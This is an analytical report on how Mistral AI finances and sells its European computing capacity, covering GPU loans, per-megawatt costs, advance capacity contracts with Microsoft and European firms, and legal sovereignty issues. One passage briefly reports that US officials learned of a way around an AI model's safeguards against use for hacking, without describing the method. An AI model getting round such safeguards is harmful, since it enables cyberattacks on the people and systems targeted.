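Linklaters says the GPUs will train Mistral's own models as well as its customers' models. Mistral therefore presumably has to pay the project for some of its computing, and the banks depend on Mistral being able to pay. This makes the loan less separate from Mistral than its name suggests.

Some of the lenders also had other reasons to support Mistral. Bpifrance and BNP Paribas own shares in it, and BNP Paribas and HSBC are customers. The loan is therefore slightly weaker evidence of the project's quality than it would be if none of the seven lenders had other ties to the company.

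### Why Mistral used both shares and loans

Money from shareholders suits research because a training run may fail, and shareholders have no right to be repaid on a particular date. A bank can't repossess a training run. GPUs are better security for a loan because they can earn a monthly income and have some resale value.

Borrowing also let the existing shareholders keep more of the company. If Mistral had sold €714 million of shares instead in March, at its 2025 valuation, the new investors would have received almost 6% of the company. At the September price, they would have received less than 4%.

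But loan repayments don't fall when income does. If Mistral pays 7% interest and repays the loan in equal yearly amounts over five years (both are assumptions), it owes about $200 million a year. That is a fifth of the $1 billion in annual recurring revenue it was aiming for by the end of 2026. The equity round made these repayments easier to meet, and it probably also made the next loan easier to get, since lenders want shareholders to take losses first.

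### What a GPU costs

The loan works out at about $60,000 for each of the 13,800 GPUs. A GPU running continuously for five years (43,800 hours) would have to earn $1.37 an hour to repay that sum.

SiliconANGLE's *LLM developer Mistral AI raises $830M in debt financing* (2026) describes a GB300 as one unit containing two GPUs. If Mistral had bought 13,800 such units, it would have 27,600 GPUs at half the price each. But they would need 55 MW by Mensch's rule of two kilowatts per GPU, and the site has only 44 MW. So Linklaters' lower count of 13,800 GPUs is probably correct.

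The true cost per hour is likely to be higher than $1.37, for several reasons:

- Interest at the assumed 7% raises it to about $1.67.
- Banks rarely lend the full price of a project. If Mistral paid for part of the equipment itself, the loan leaves that part out.
- The loan covers installation, operation and maintenance, but it isn't clear whether this includes five years of electricity and rent to Eclairion.
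- GPUs stand idle at times. If customers or Mistral use them 70% of the time, the $1.67 becomes about $2.40 for each hour of use.

On the other hand, if part of the loan does pay for running the machines, the equipment itself cost less than $60,000 per GPU.

Mistral doesn't publish its price per GPU-hour, so outsiders can't subtract these costs from it to find a margin.

### What a megawatt costs

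Mistral's figures imply two very different costs per megawatt. It announced a €1.2 billion investment in Sweden, and the first facility at Borlänge has 23 MW, which works out to about €52 million per megawatt. Its whole programme in France and Sweden is worth €4 billion, and the target for the end of 2027 is 200 MW, which works out to €20 million per megawatt.

The Swedish figure may be too high because the €1.2 billion could pay for more than the first 23 MW. Tech.eu's *Mistral boss calls for European unity in AI race* (2026) describes the data center as part of the investment. EcoDataCenter (2026) says the total includes data centers, computing capacity and "localized AI capabilities", but doesn't price them separately. BeBeez reported that Mistral is leasing capacity at the site, so the total may also include years of rent.

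The €20 million figure is almost certainly too low. If the Swedish site takes €1.2 billion of the €4 billion, Mistral has €2.8 billion left for the other 177 MW, or about €16 million per megawatt. The March loan alone comes to about €26 million per megawatt, assuming the 13,800 GPUs draw 28 MW. That excludes the building, which Eclairion had already paid for.

One explanation is that the €4 billion was only what Mistral had committed so far, not the full price of 200 MW. W.Media's *Mistral announces AI data center expansion plans, forays into industrial AI engineering* describes a programme to reach 200 MW by 2027 and 1 GW by 2030. €4 billion can't buy a gigawatt, so it probably isn't the full price of 200 MW either. Customers, landlords or lenders might also pay for some equipment that Mistral counts in its capacity but not in its spending.

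Mistral also had not spent most of the money yet. Euronews wrote in September that the company was "already spending" €4 billion, but a month earlier Nolan had put its spending on physical infrastructure at "hundreds of millions".

### How much of a gigawatt €3 billion would buy

Two estimates for a whole gigawatt are closer to the Swedish price. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that building a gigawatt of capacity costs $50 billion to $60 billion, according to SiliconANGLE. Mensch's $50 billion example includes five years of electricity. The table converts both estimates into euros at September's exchange rate, and its figures apply if Mistral spends the entire round on capacity.

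| Basis for the price | Million € per MW | Capacity for €3 billion | Share of 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| €4 billion programme, if it buys 200 MW | 20 | 150 MW | 15% |
| March loan, if the GPUs draw 28 MW | 26 | about 115 MW | 12% |
| Mensch's example | 43 | 70 MW | 7% |
| Huang's estimate | 43–52 | 58–70 MW | 6–7% |
| Swedish investment, if it buys only 23 MW | 52 | 58 MW | 6% |

Neither Huang nor Mensch is an independent source, since Huang sells the most expensive part of a data center and Mensch was explaining why Europe should build more of them. The loan figure is better evidence because it comes from an actual transaction, but it excludes the building and perhaps some of the equipment. A complete gigawatt therefore probably costs Mistral well over €26 billion, and €3 billion is likely to pay for nearer 7% of it than 15%.

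At Mensch's price, a gigawatt would cost €43 billion, or twice what investors thought the whole company was worth.

Mistral can build more than the table suggests if it borrows. Going from 44 MW to 200 MW would cost €6.7 billion at Mensch's price. If lenders covered 70% of that, Mistral would have to find about €2 billion. The 70% is only an illustration, because the March loan doesn't show the real proportion. Mistral could take the €2 billion from the Series D and have €1 billion left, about as much as it was spending on research and development in 2026.

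The same calculation for the full gigawatt gives a total of €41 billion, with about €12 billion from Mistral, four times the size of this round. Mensch's price includes some running costs that customers' payments would cover as they arrived, so Mistral might need less up front, but it would still have to raise a lot more money.

The €3 billion round could plausibly pay for Mistral's share of the 2027 target if banks lend most of the rest, but it can't cover Mistral's share of the 2030 target. Mistral was also asking customers for multi-year commitments, which can reassure lenders before construction starts that a data center will have income.

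### Can the Swedish site bring in €2 billion?

Mistral reportedly expects its €1.2 billion investment in Sweden to bring in more than €2 billion in revenue over five years. If the €1.2 billion covers all the costs, that would leave more than €800 million, or over 40% of the revenue.

This forecast looks very much like Mensch's gigawatt example scaled down. At the same $20 billion a year per gigawatt, 23 MW would bring in $2.3 billion over five years, or almost exactly €2 billion. Mistral may have reached the two figures separately, but if it used the same assumption for both, the Swedish forecast adds no new evidence that a data center can earn that much.

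A supply of 23 MW would power 11,500 GPUs at two kilowatts each. Each GPU would need to earn about €4 an hour, day and night, for five years. The Vera Rubin GPUs planned for the site may use more power, in which case there would be fewer of them and each would have to earn more.

The next table assumes that Mistral's forecast is based on a full data center and steady prices. Mistral hasn't published its assumptions, so the forecast may already allow for some unused capacity or falling prices.

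| What happens | Five-year revenue | Left after €1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes to plan | €2.0 billion | €800 million |
| No income for the first seven months | €1.77 billion | €570 million |
| Mistral sells 80% of the capacity | €1.6 billion | €400 million |
| Prices fall 15% a year | €1.48 billion | €280 million |
| Mistral uses 30% for its own training | €1.4 billion | €200 million |
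| It sells 80% and prices fall 15% a year | €1.19 billion | Nothing |

None of these changes is extreme. Mistral's first GB200 racks also took seven months to start running, and a customer who rents GPUs for office hours leaves them idle at night. Ordinary idle time and a steady fall in prices would together use up the whole margin, even before interest.

Training could be the most awkward problem because it is part of the plan. EcoDataCenter says the site will support both developing and running Mistral's next models. The more of the site Mistral uses for training, the less capacity it can sell. Mistral might find this worthwhile, since it would otherwise have to rent machines, but lenders need the income from selling that capacity.

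### What happens as the GPUs get older

A company spreads the cost of a machine over the years it expects to use it, which accountants call depreciation. Over five years, a $60,000 GPU costs $12,000 a year, or $1.37 an hour. If it earns a useful income for only three years, it costs $20,000 a year, or $2.29 an hour.

An old GPU usually still works, but customers may not pay much for it. When a new generation produces more tokens for the same electricity, competitors who own the new GPUs can charge less per token and still make a profit. Mistral would have to match their prices or keep machines that nobody wants to rent. In a data center with a fixed power supply, the old GPUs also take up electricity that newer ones could use to produce more tokens.

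Mistral may face this problem within its own business. It plans to start using Vera Rubin GPUs in Sweden when the GB300s near Paris are only about a year old. It can reduce the effect by moving its training to the newest machines and using the older ones for inference. This would work well if customers wanted enough tokens to keep the older GPUs busy.

Computing capacity was apparently scarce in 2026. Mensch said in *Can Europe Build an AI Champion?* that there weren't enough chips or memory, and that Mistral had to decide which AI labs and other customers got capacity first. He had an obvious interest in saying this, but it fits the shortage SemiAnalysis found. During a shortage, prices don't usually fall much and few machines stand idle.

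But Borlänge isn't due to open until 2027, so its five years would run into 2032. Many other companies are also building data centers, and Mensch didn't claim to know whether the American hyperscalers were spending too much. He said coding was driving demand. If other uses don't pay off for customers, the shortage could end while Mistral is still repaying its loans.

Mistral can protect itself by signing customers to long, fixed-price contracts before it buys the GPUs. This shifts some of the risk to the customers, who may still be paying 2027 prices when newer GPUs are cheaper to rent. They will probably want a discount in return. With a 20% discount, the Swedish site would bring in €1.6 billion even if every GPU were busy.

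## Who agreed to buy capacity before it was built?

In the summer of 2026, six large organizations promised to pay for computing capacity that Mistral had mostly not built yet. Microsoft agreed in July to spend billions of dollars. In August, five European companies and institutions made multi-year commitments through what Mistral calls European Compute Units, or ECUs. Neither Mistral nor the buyers has published how much capacity any buyer will get.

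### How a European Compute Unit works

Mistral AI describes the units only in outline. Together with press reports, the outline suggests the following steps:

1. A company commits to buying capacity for several years.
2. Mistral adds up the commitments and uses them to decide what to build, where, and for whom. It can also show them to a bank as evidence that a new data center will have income.
3. Mistral finds a building with enough power and installs the GPUs.
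4. The buyer spends its units on any product available on Mistral Compute. TechCentral.ie gives inference, training and adapting models as examples.

The last step makes a long commitment easier to accept. A company signing in 2026 can't know whether it will want to train its own model in 2030 or just buy tokens, and ECUs let it decide later.

The commitment lasts around five years with no early exit, according to The Next Web's *Five of Europe's biggest companies just bought compute Mistral has not built*, which cites a statement by Mistral's technology chief, Lacroix, to European Business Magazine. Mistral's own announcement describes the commitment only as "multi-year". Dragos, in *Sovereign. But French*, a newsletter on European venture capital, also gives five years but names no source, so the figure may well come from the same statement.

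VentureBeat's *Mistral AI wants to build 1 gigawatt of European compute by 2030* compares ECUs to power-purchase agreements, in which a company promises to buy electricity from a wind farm for perhaps ten or fifteen years and the developer borrows against that promise to build it. The comparison explains the financing well, but an hour of GPU time becomes less useful as the GPU ages, whereas a unit of electricity stays just as useful throughout the contract.

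It's also unclear when the buyers pay. The Next Web writes that they "commit money now", and Dragos writes that they pre-fund the data centers. Mistral mentions commitments but no advance payments. Under a normal power-purchase agreement, the customer pays as the electricity arrives, and banks or shareholders fund construction. If ECUs work the same way, they help Mistral borrow but don't directly fund its GPUs.

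Dragos also writes that Mistral builds only after customers have committed. That can't be true of all its sites, because Mistral announced the Borlänge site in February, six months before it announced ECUs.

### What Mistral left out

The Next Web notes that Mistral has not published the capacity, price or delivery dates of any unit. Mistral also hasn't said what happens if it delivers late. A buyer might get money back, extra time at the end of the contract, the right to cancel, or nothing.

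Mistral also hasn't defined the unit. It could be a fixed number of hours on a certain GPU, or a sum of money to spend at Mistral's prices at the time. Since buyers can switch between products, Mistral must have some rate for converting GPU time into tokens or software subscriptions, and whoever sets that rate has a lot of influence over what the units are worth.

The five buyers' contracts may spell out their commitments in full, but companies rarely publish such terms. Outsiders can't tell from the announcement whether the buyers have committed €50 million or €5 billion.

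### The five buyers, and Factory

The buyers are ASML, Capgemini, Caisse des Dépôts, CMA CGM and Amadeus, a Spanish company that runs booking systems for airlines and travel agencies. The Next Web takes this list from the news site Sifted. VentureBeat names all of them except Caisse des Dépôts.

TechCentral.ie adds a sixth, Factory, but this is probably a mistake, as there is no good evidence that Factory bought ECUs. Mistral's announcement quotes Factory's chief executive only in the part about hosting other companies' models, while the heads of ASML, CMA CGM, Amadeus and Caisse des Dépôts appear in the part about long-term capacity. TechCentral.ie may have listed every company it found in the announcement.

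The buyers said little about the size of their commitments. Luis Maroto of Amadeus came closest to discussing them, saying that businesses need confidence to make "long-horizon commitments at scale". Rodolphe Saadé of CMA CGM praised Mistral's technology and didn't mention future capacity.

More buyers may follow, because Mistral invites companies on its website to reserve capacity in Europe for long-term growth.

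### A hypothetical example

The numbers in this example are invented, though the price is close to what each GPU at Borlänge would have to earn to meet Mistral's forecast. A manufacturer commits to 500 GPUs for five years from January 2028, at €4 per GPU-hour, day and night. That costs €17.5 million a year, or €87.6 million in total.

Suppose first that Mistral delivers a year late. The manufacturer still needs the computing, so it rents 500 GPUs elsewhere and, because GPUs are scarce, has to pay €5 per GPU-hour, or €21.9 million for the year. If it pays Mistral only on delivery, the delay costs it an extra €4.4 million. If it has to pay Mistral from January 2028 regardless, and the unused units expire, it pays both suppliers for the same year.

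Suppose instead that Mistral delivers on time but market prices halve after two years, to €2 an hour. If the units are a fixed number of GPU-hours, the manufacturer must keep paying €4 for three more years. If the units are a sum of money to spend at current prices, the manufacturer can use 1,000 GPUs for what 500 used to cost. Mistral then has to supply the extra 500 and can't sell them to anyone else.

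| What happens | Contract term | Manufacturer loses | Mistral loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year late | Payment on delivery | €4.4 million | €17.5 million of income that year |
| One year late | Payment from January 2028, unused units expire | €21.9 million | Nothing from this customer |
| Prices halve after two years | Fixed number of GPU-hours | €26.3 million | Nothing |
| Prices halve after two years | Sum of money, spent at current prices | Nothing | €26.3 million |

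In the last two rows, the contract's definition of a unit determines which side the same €26.3 million falls on. The ban on early exit doesn't settle this, but it makes the fixed version much worse for the buyer.

Mistral could recover the lost income in the first row if the five years start when the GPUs start running. It would still need money in 2028 to pay interest on the debt for equipment it had already bought. If it couldn't pay, its lenders would lose money too, and customers who had paid in advance might have to wait with its other creditors to be repaid.

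If prices instead rose to €6 an hour, the fixed price would save the manufacturer €8.8 million a year. The manufacturer would also have GPUs when others might not get any, which is probably the main reason to sign in a shortage like that of 2026.

Late delivery seems the more likely of the two problems to arise early. Dragos calls it the biggest threat to Mistral's plans, because very few organizations in Europe have built AI clusters on this scale. Signed contracts can make borrowing cheaper but can't get the grid operator to connect a site sooner. cloudmagazin (2026) made the same point about the Microsoft deal.

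At two kilowatts each, the 500 GPUs in the example need one megawatt. Five buyers of that size would use 2.5% of the 200 MW Mistral wants by the end of 2027. To fill all of it, they would each need 20,000 GPUs, which would cost each buyer about €700 million a year.

### What Microsoft agreed to

Microsoft and Mistral announced their agreement on 21 July 2026, three weeks before the ECUs. Microsoft and Mistral (2026) called it a "multibillion-dollar agreement" under which Mistral would add thousands of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs in Europe and Microsoft would use part of the capacity. *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal* (Dastin) quotes Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, as saying the deal included no new shareholding. Microsoft already owned some Mistral shares. Mistral's chief executive, Mensch, declined to give specifics.

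The length of the contract, the number of GPUs and the payment schedule are all unknown. The headlines also differ on whether Microsoft will "fund" the expansion or rent the finished capacity. If it pays in advance, Mistral can buy GPUs with the money. If it pays monthly once the machines are running, Mistral has to raise the money first, though a bank would readily lend against Microsoft's commitment.

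"Multibillion" should mean the contract is worth at least $2 billion, or €1.7 billion. At €4 an hour, renting one GPU for five years costs about €175,000, so that sum would rent about 9,800 GPUs, which would need about 20 MW. The number of GPUs could be higher if the customer got a discount, as one this big would expect, or if the contract were shorter.

This is close to the 23 MW that Mistral plans for the first stage at Borlänge, which is due to get the same generation of GPUs, so Microsoft may have taken most of that site. But Dastin reported that customers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud, would be able to develop software using Mistral's data centers in France, and Borlänge is in Sweden. The companies' release mentions only Europe. Mistral may plan to install Vera Rubin GPUs in France as well, or Microsoft may use several sites.

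Besides agreeing to rent capacity from Mistral, Microsoft added Mistral Medium 3.5 to Foundry and to Copilot Studio, its tool for making AI agents. It also added OCR 4, Mistral's model for reading documents, to Foundry. Customers who run Microsoft's software in their own data centers can use Mistral's open models there, even without an internet connection. The two companies also plan to look for customers together, pay for trial projects and offer Azure credits.

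Microsoft gets European capacity without building all of it. It already combines its own data centers with leased ones and capacity from other providers, so renting from Mistral isn't a new kind of arrangement. Microsoft also gets a European option to offer banks and governments that worry about American suppliers, though a contract with Microsoft may not resolve that worry.

La Clé Publique thought the deal revealed more about Mistral's direction than the €3 billion round did, because Microsoft had long sold Mistral's models and now used its machines too.

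### Depending on one large customer

If Microsoft spends $2 billion over five years, it will pay Mistral $400 million a year. That is 40% of the $1 billion in annual recurring revenue Mistral was aiming for by the end of 2026. Mistral expects to be much bigger by the time the GPUs are running, so Microsoft's share of revenue may be lower, but it could easily be Mistral's largest customer by a wide margin.

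Having Microsoft as a tenant is mostly good for Mistral while the contract lasts. Microsoft is about as likely to pay its bills as any company, and VentureBeat describes it as a tenant that makes the whole expansion less risky. A bank could lend against a contract with Microsoft even if it knew nothing about ECUs.

Mistral would be in a weak bargaining position when the contract ends. It would have thousands of used GPUs that would be hard to rent to anyone else, and Microsoft would know this. Microsoft could ask for a much lower price, or leave if it had built enough capacity of its own by then. If it left, Mistral could have an almost empty site and perhaps a loan to repay.

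The deal also makes it easier for European companies to get Mistral's models through Microsoft. If many of them do, Mistral will still earn money, but Microsoft will have the relationship with those customers.

If Mistral has only half of its planned GPUs ready on time, Microsoft and the ECU buyers will compete for them. Neither contract's priority rules are public, but one very large customer usually has more leverage than five smaller ones.

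### How independent is the demand?

Most of the ECU buyers had some connection with Mistral beyond buying its products. ASML's connection is the strongest. It invested €1.3 billion in 2025 and received about 11% of Mistral and an advisory seat on its Strategic Committee, which went to ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, according to RTTNews.

ASML therefore stood to gain if Mistral looked successful. The new shares sold in September will have reduced ASML's holding to roughly a tenth, depending on how many of them it bought. At Mistral's €21 billion valuation, a tenth is worth €2.1 billion, so every 1% added to the valuation was worth about €21 million to ASML. That's more than the manufacturer in the example pays in a year. Mistral announced the ECUs on 11 August, four weeks before the funding round, and an impressive list of customers can only have helped it raise the money.

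There is no evidence that ASML reasoned this way, and it does have uses for Mistral's models in its machines. But Janardan Menon, a Jefferies analyst, had already questioned its motives. He thought the investment was mainly geopolitical, and that ASML didn't need to own part of an AI company to use AI. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, denied that geopolitics was the main reason. Both views are in The Star's *Mistral emerges as Europe's best AI hope* (2025), a Bloomberg report.

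Caisse des Dépôts, a public institution, owns about half of Bpifrance, which holds Mistral shares and took part in the March loan. It also controls the postal group that owns La Banque Postale, another lender Linklaters lists. So the French state is indirectly one of Mistral's owners, lenders and customers. It may have good reasons for wanting a European cloud, but they differ from a company's reasons for buying one.

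The state may have influenced other buyers. The Star reported that President Macron had directly encouraged large French companies to work with Mistral. Three of the five buyers are French.

Saadé, the head of CMA CGM, was among Mistral's first investors in 2023, and his company was already a major customer. Capgemini installs Mistral's models for its own clients, so it could pass some of the capacity on to them. Amadeus seems to have the fewest ties to Mistral, which makes its commitment the most informative of the five about the wider market.

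Microsoft also owns shares in Mistral, but the holding is tiny compared with what Microsoft spends on data centers, so the company has little reason to spend billions to support that holding. Its order is therefore better evidence that someone needs the capacity. Dragos suggests that Microsoft structured its role with EU antitrust scrutiny in mind, but neither company gave that as a reason for leaving new shares out of the deal.

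### Is this just how infrastructure gets built?

Mistral's supporters can reply that selling capacity in advance to partners is normal. Banks want signed customers before they lend for a power plant or pipeline, and the first customers are usually companies that already know the developer. Dragos, who is otherwise skeptical of Mistral, calls long-term purchase agreements a prerequisite and a smart way to finance the plan.

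In a study prompted by the EU's planned AI "gigafactories", the think tank interface found that data centers in the United States and China usually start with one or a few anchor customers that need a huge amount of computing. It concluded that only leading AI labs need enough to play that role. Europe had just one such lab, Mistral, so a European project would probably have to combine many customers with smaller needs.

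ECUs do roughly that. Lightspeed, an investor in Mistral, similarly argues for them on the grounds that Europe has no hyperscaler of its own with worldwide demand to fill new data centers. Mistral can also use a large part of the capacity itself, and it has found an anchor customer outside Europe in Microsoft.

The reply is convincing about the financing. A bank mainly cares whether ASML will pay, and owning shares in Mistral doesn't make ASML less likely to. It may even make ASML more patient if a site opens late. But the reason for the purchase matters a great deal when judging demand for a European AI cloud, because Mistral can find only so many customers among its shareholders and the French state, and filling a gigawatt of capacity would take far more.

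Some of Mistral's partners also bought from other providers or backed other projects. Airbus uses AI tools it developed with Mistral, but Marchandon and Lo Nostro reported in *Airbus picks Iliad's Scaleway for AI, defence work in sovereignty push* that it signed a multi-year contract with Scaleway in July to support those tools. Airbus wanted European infrastructure for sensitive industrial and defense work, which Mistral sells, but it may have needed more general cloud services than Mistral offered.

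Capgemini also belongs to AION, a consortium bidding to build one of the EU's gigafactories in France. According to EDF, the other members include Scaleway and Orange, which is one of Mistral's launch partners. If AION wins, Capgemini will have an interest in a second large source of European computing, which could compete with Mistral for customers. Capgemini's commitment to Mistral is no weaker for this, but the bid suggests it didn't want to depend on one supplier.

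### HUMAIN and Saudi Arabia

On 24 August 2026 Mistral announced a collaboration with HUMAIN, a Saudi state-backed AI company. The two plan to develop models together, starting with cybersecurity and voice, as well as models that work well in Arabic. They also want to sell AI jointly to regulated industries in Saudi Arabia. Mistral (2026) put the size of the collaboration "in the hundreds of millions of Euros".

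Mistral promised only to "explore" using HUMAIN's infrastructure for customers in the region. HUMAIN didn't commit to buying any of Mistral's European capacity, so this wasn't an advance sale, although Mistral mentioned it in the same post as the Microsoft deal and the ECUs.

The announcement shows no binding commitment by either side. Mistral didn't specify who would pay the hundreds of millions, over how many years, or for what. The post ends with a warning that results may differ because of "subsequent commercial agreements", so at least some of the contracts covering those terms probably didn't exist yet. The companies may have signed something more definite in private, but until they publish it, none of the money should count as demand or financing for Mistral's data centers in Europe.

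## Does using Mistral's infrastructure free a customer from foreign control?

Using Mistral's infrastructure only partly frees a customer from foreign control. A customer that moves from an American cloud to Mistral gets a French operator and can keep its own copy of many of the models. But the processors are still American, and US courts may have jurisdiction over Mistral itself.

Independence is the main reason Mistral gives for buying its capacity. In the foreword to Mistral AI's policy playbook for Europe, Mensch warned of a continent "increasingly reliant on foreign dominance". A customer who shares this worry may want to control four things:

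- where its data sits
- which country's authorities can demand the data from the operator
- whether someone can withdraw the model
- who supplies the hardware

A customer can have one of these without the others. An American cloud company can store data in Frankfurt, for example, and still have to hand it over under a US warrant.

### The order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to switch off both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available.

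The government's letter gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around the safeguards against using Fable 5 for hacking. Anthropic argued that the method had found only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order an escalation in US use of export controls on AI models.

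The restriction lasted less than three weeks. The Commerce Department lifted it on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day, but AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reported that Mythos 5 returned only for American organizations that the government had approved. European customers therefore still couldn't use the stronger model. OpenAI was also temporarily limiting its new GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers at the administration's request.

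The order applied according to the user's nationality, so running the models on European servers would not have protected a European customer. The order helped Mistral more than older worries about data had, because a company that builds its customer service on a model can't work without it. Bergqvist, Mistral's finance chief, did not name Anthropic but told Landauro and Howcroft that "there is politics involved in the access of these solutions".

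It's harder to say how much demand the order created. Mistral announced the Microsoft deal within six weeks of the order and the European Compute Units within nine. Contracts of that size usually take longer to negotiate, so some of the demand probably existed before June. None of the buyers Mistral quoted in August mentioned the order. Luis Maroto of Amadeus came closest, saying that "operating continuity" was becoming more important to all companies.

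### Where the data sits

Customers who use Mistral's European endpoint have fairly good control over where their data goes, although there is an exception for sub-processors and account data may go elsewhere.

Mistral AI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2026) gives the company general permission to appoint sub-processors and to send personal data outside Europe under legal safeguards. A customer has ten days to object to a new sub-processor and can do so only on data protection grounds. If the two sides can't agree, Mistral may end the contract, so a bank that depends on the service has little power to block a sub-processor.

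Customers also can't easily check where Mistral processes their requests. Mistral advises them to log the address to which they send each request, but this doesn't prove where the processing happened. A customer can ask for documents and, if those aren't enough, pay for one on-site audit a year, with at least 90 days' notice.

### Which country's law can reach Mistral

The US law that European customers worry about most is the CLOUD Act of 2018. It grew out of a drugs case in which investigators wanted data that Microsoft stored in Ireland. An appeals court ruled in 2016 that the law of the time didn't cover data abroad, and Congress changed the law, as the US Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* recounts. If American investigators want the text of a customer's prompts from a cloud company, they now need roughly three things:

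1. The company must fall under US jurisdiction.
2. The company must have "possession, custody, or control" of the data. The country where it stores the data doesn't matter.
3. A judge must find probable cause to believe that the data contains evidence of a crime. The warrant has to describe that data specifically.

Mistral's French nationality doesn't by itself exempt it from the US CLOUD Act. In *Application of the CLOUD Act to EU Entities*, Ramos, Maciejewski and Jongen (2022) advised the Dutch government on how a European company could avoid the law completely. They wrote that the safest way was to have no related company in the United States and no significant business there, including no sales to American customers. They also wrote that any office in the country, even a branch, gives the US government jurisdiction.

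Mistral was building an office in Palo Alto, California, and hiring there by late 2024, according to Semafor's *AI company Mistral is latest European startup to eye expansion* (2024). It now sells inference from several American data centers, and Bergqvist named North America as one of its main areas of growth. US courts therefore probably have jurisdiction over Mistral for at least some purposes.

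US authorities can't necessarily get every customer's data. When a foreign company isn't "essentially at home" in the United States, American courts normally have power only over matters connected to its business there. A warrant for the files of a French hospital with no link to the United States might well fail. The Justice Department calls this a fact-specific question, so neither Mistral nor its critics can answer it for every customer in advance.

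A customer's exposure to US court orders could depend heavily on which data Mistral's American staff can access. US courts can order a European provider's American subsidiary to hand over customer data that it controls, according to Global Data Review (2019). Skadden (2019) explains that control means a legal right or a practical ability to access the data. If an engineer in California can read a German customer's prompts while fixing a fault, keeping the servers in France may not protect those prompts from a US court order. A customer could reasonably ask Mistral to rule out such access in the contract.

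Mistral's American shareholders, who include Nvidia, Microsoft and PSG Equity, are a smaller legal problem than its American business. Ramos and colleagues say a European company can't escape the law if it has a US parent, because the parent would count as controlling its subsidiary's data. A minority shareholder doesn't normally have that control, and no American investor is known to control Mistral. All the new shares sold in September make up only about 14% of the company. But an American company could buy Mistral, and that would change the legal position of every customer. Bergqvist said a stock market listing was an option but gave no date.

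US authorities can also seek data from Mistral's American suppliers. Google handled some personal data for Mistral in 2025, and investigators could ask Google for whatever it holds without involving Mistral. Digital Realty, which agreed to host a Mistral cluster near Paris, is also American, but it probably doesn't control the data on the servers if it can't open them.

Lawyers disagree about how much encryption helps. Ramos and colleagues thought it would be hard to show that a provider possesses data if it doesn't have the key. But legal scholars at the University of Cologne, in an opinion for the German interior ministry, warned that a provider that regularly gets US requests may have to preserve data, and risks penalties if it cuts off its own access to the data, according to heise online's *US Authorities Have Far-Reaching Access to European Cloud Data*. They also pointed to section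 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a separate law for intelligence agencies. Encryption helps less with inference, because a model normally has to process the prompt unencrypted.

European data protection authorities may forbid a company to pass data to a foreign government, so Mistral could receive an American order to disclose data and a European order not to.

A French operator also has to obey French law, and the US Justice Department lists France among the countries that claim the power to demand data stored abroad. Mistral promises in its contract to tell the customer if the law requires it to process data against the customer's instructions, unless the law forbids it from doing so. A French ministry may accept this, but for a bank in Germany or a police agency in Singapore, Mistral is itself a foreign supplier, and the French state indirectly owns part of it.

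### Security certifications

Mistral AI says it complies with SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001/27701. SOC 2 Type II is an auditor's report on whether a company's security controls worked over a period of time, and the ISO standards cover how a company manages security and privacy. Compliance is useful evidence that Mistral handles data carefully, but it doesn't determine which governments can demand that data.

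Mistral doesn't list SecNumCloud, the qualification that the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI gives to cloud services. To qualify, a service must have close to 300 requirements checked by an independent auditor, according to Scaleway, which markets its own services to customers who want to leave clouds subject to the CLOUD Act. In a job advert, Mistral asks for knowledge of SecNumCloud, the French health-data standard HDS and the German cloud standard C5, and says the new employee will work out which further certifications would bring in customers. This suggests that Mistral is interested in these certifications, but it doesn't show that it has applied for any.

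A customer who needs a SecNumCloud-qualified cloud can still use some Mistral models through Outscale, a cloud company owned by Dassault Systèmes. Deun announced two of them on Outscale's qualified cloud in *OUTSCALE enriches its offering with Mistral Embed & Mistral Medium*. Outscale later added Mistral's chat assistant and Studio, according to Dassault Systèmes' *A New Era of Sovereign AI*. The qualification belongs to Outscale, so it does not cover Mistral's own data centers.

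SecNumCloud doesn't require European technology either. S3NS, a Thales company, obtained the qualification for a cloud that runs on Google's technology (Thales, *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification*). ANSSI evidently accepts American technology if a French operator runs it with enough separation from its maker. This helps Mistral, which would otherwise have little hope of qualifying with Nvidia's processors.

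### Whether someone can withdraw the model

Mistral's clearest advantage over closed American models is that customers can download its open-weight models. The June order took effect within hours because customers could only use Fable 5 through services that Anthropic could switch off. A bank that has downloaded an open-weight model still has a working copy if Mistral goes bankrupt or withdraws the model, though the bank's right to use that copy commercially depends on the licence.

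A customer that only uses Mistral's API has less protection. Mistral can retire a model, as it did with GLM-5.2, and the customer then needs another place to run it. Finding one could take months during a GPU shortage. The right to download the weights is therefore most useful to a company that already has suitable machines or a contract with a second host.

Mistral also cannot give anyone in Europe the models that the United States withholds. A company that wants to use Mythos 5 to find flaws in its software still needs the US government's permission. It can use Mistral as a backup, but a weaker model may do the work less well.

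### Who supplies the hardware

Mistral owns its processors but has to buy them from Nvidia, and Dastin points out that the chips are American-designed.

US export rules would affect chips more slowly than they affected Fable 5. If the US government stopped Nvidia's sales to Europe, the GPUs at Bruyères-le-Châtel would presumably keep running, and Mistral's customers might not notice for a while, though repairs and replacements would get harder. Mistral's expansion plans would suffer more, because roughly three-quarters of the 200 MW it wants by the end of 2027 depends on sites that it hasn't equipped or announced yet. Companies that had bought European Compute Units could be left waiting for machines that Mistral couldn't get.

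Such a ban seems unlikely, since Nvidia would lose a large market and chipmakers need machines from the Dutch company ASML. But customers who signed up because of the June order wanted protection from decisions that had also seemed unlikely.

Foreign companies also have a stake in some of the buildings. La Clé Publique reported in September that Mistral had secured 96 MW from Campus AI at Fouju, possibly rising to 200 MW, with service due to start in early 2028. This is a firmer claim on the campus than the partners' June announcement suggested. Nvidia and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX are shareholders in Campus AI, so Nvidia, which is a supplier to Mistral and a shareholder in it, would also part-own its landlord at Fouju.

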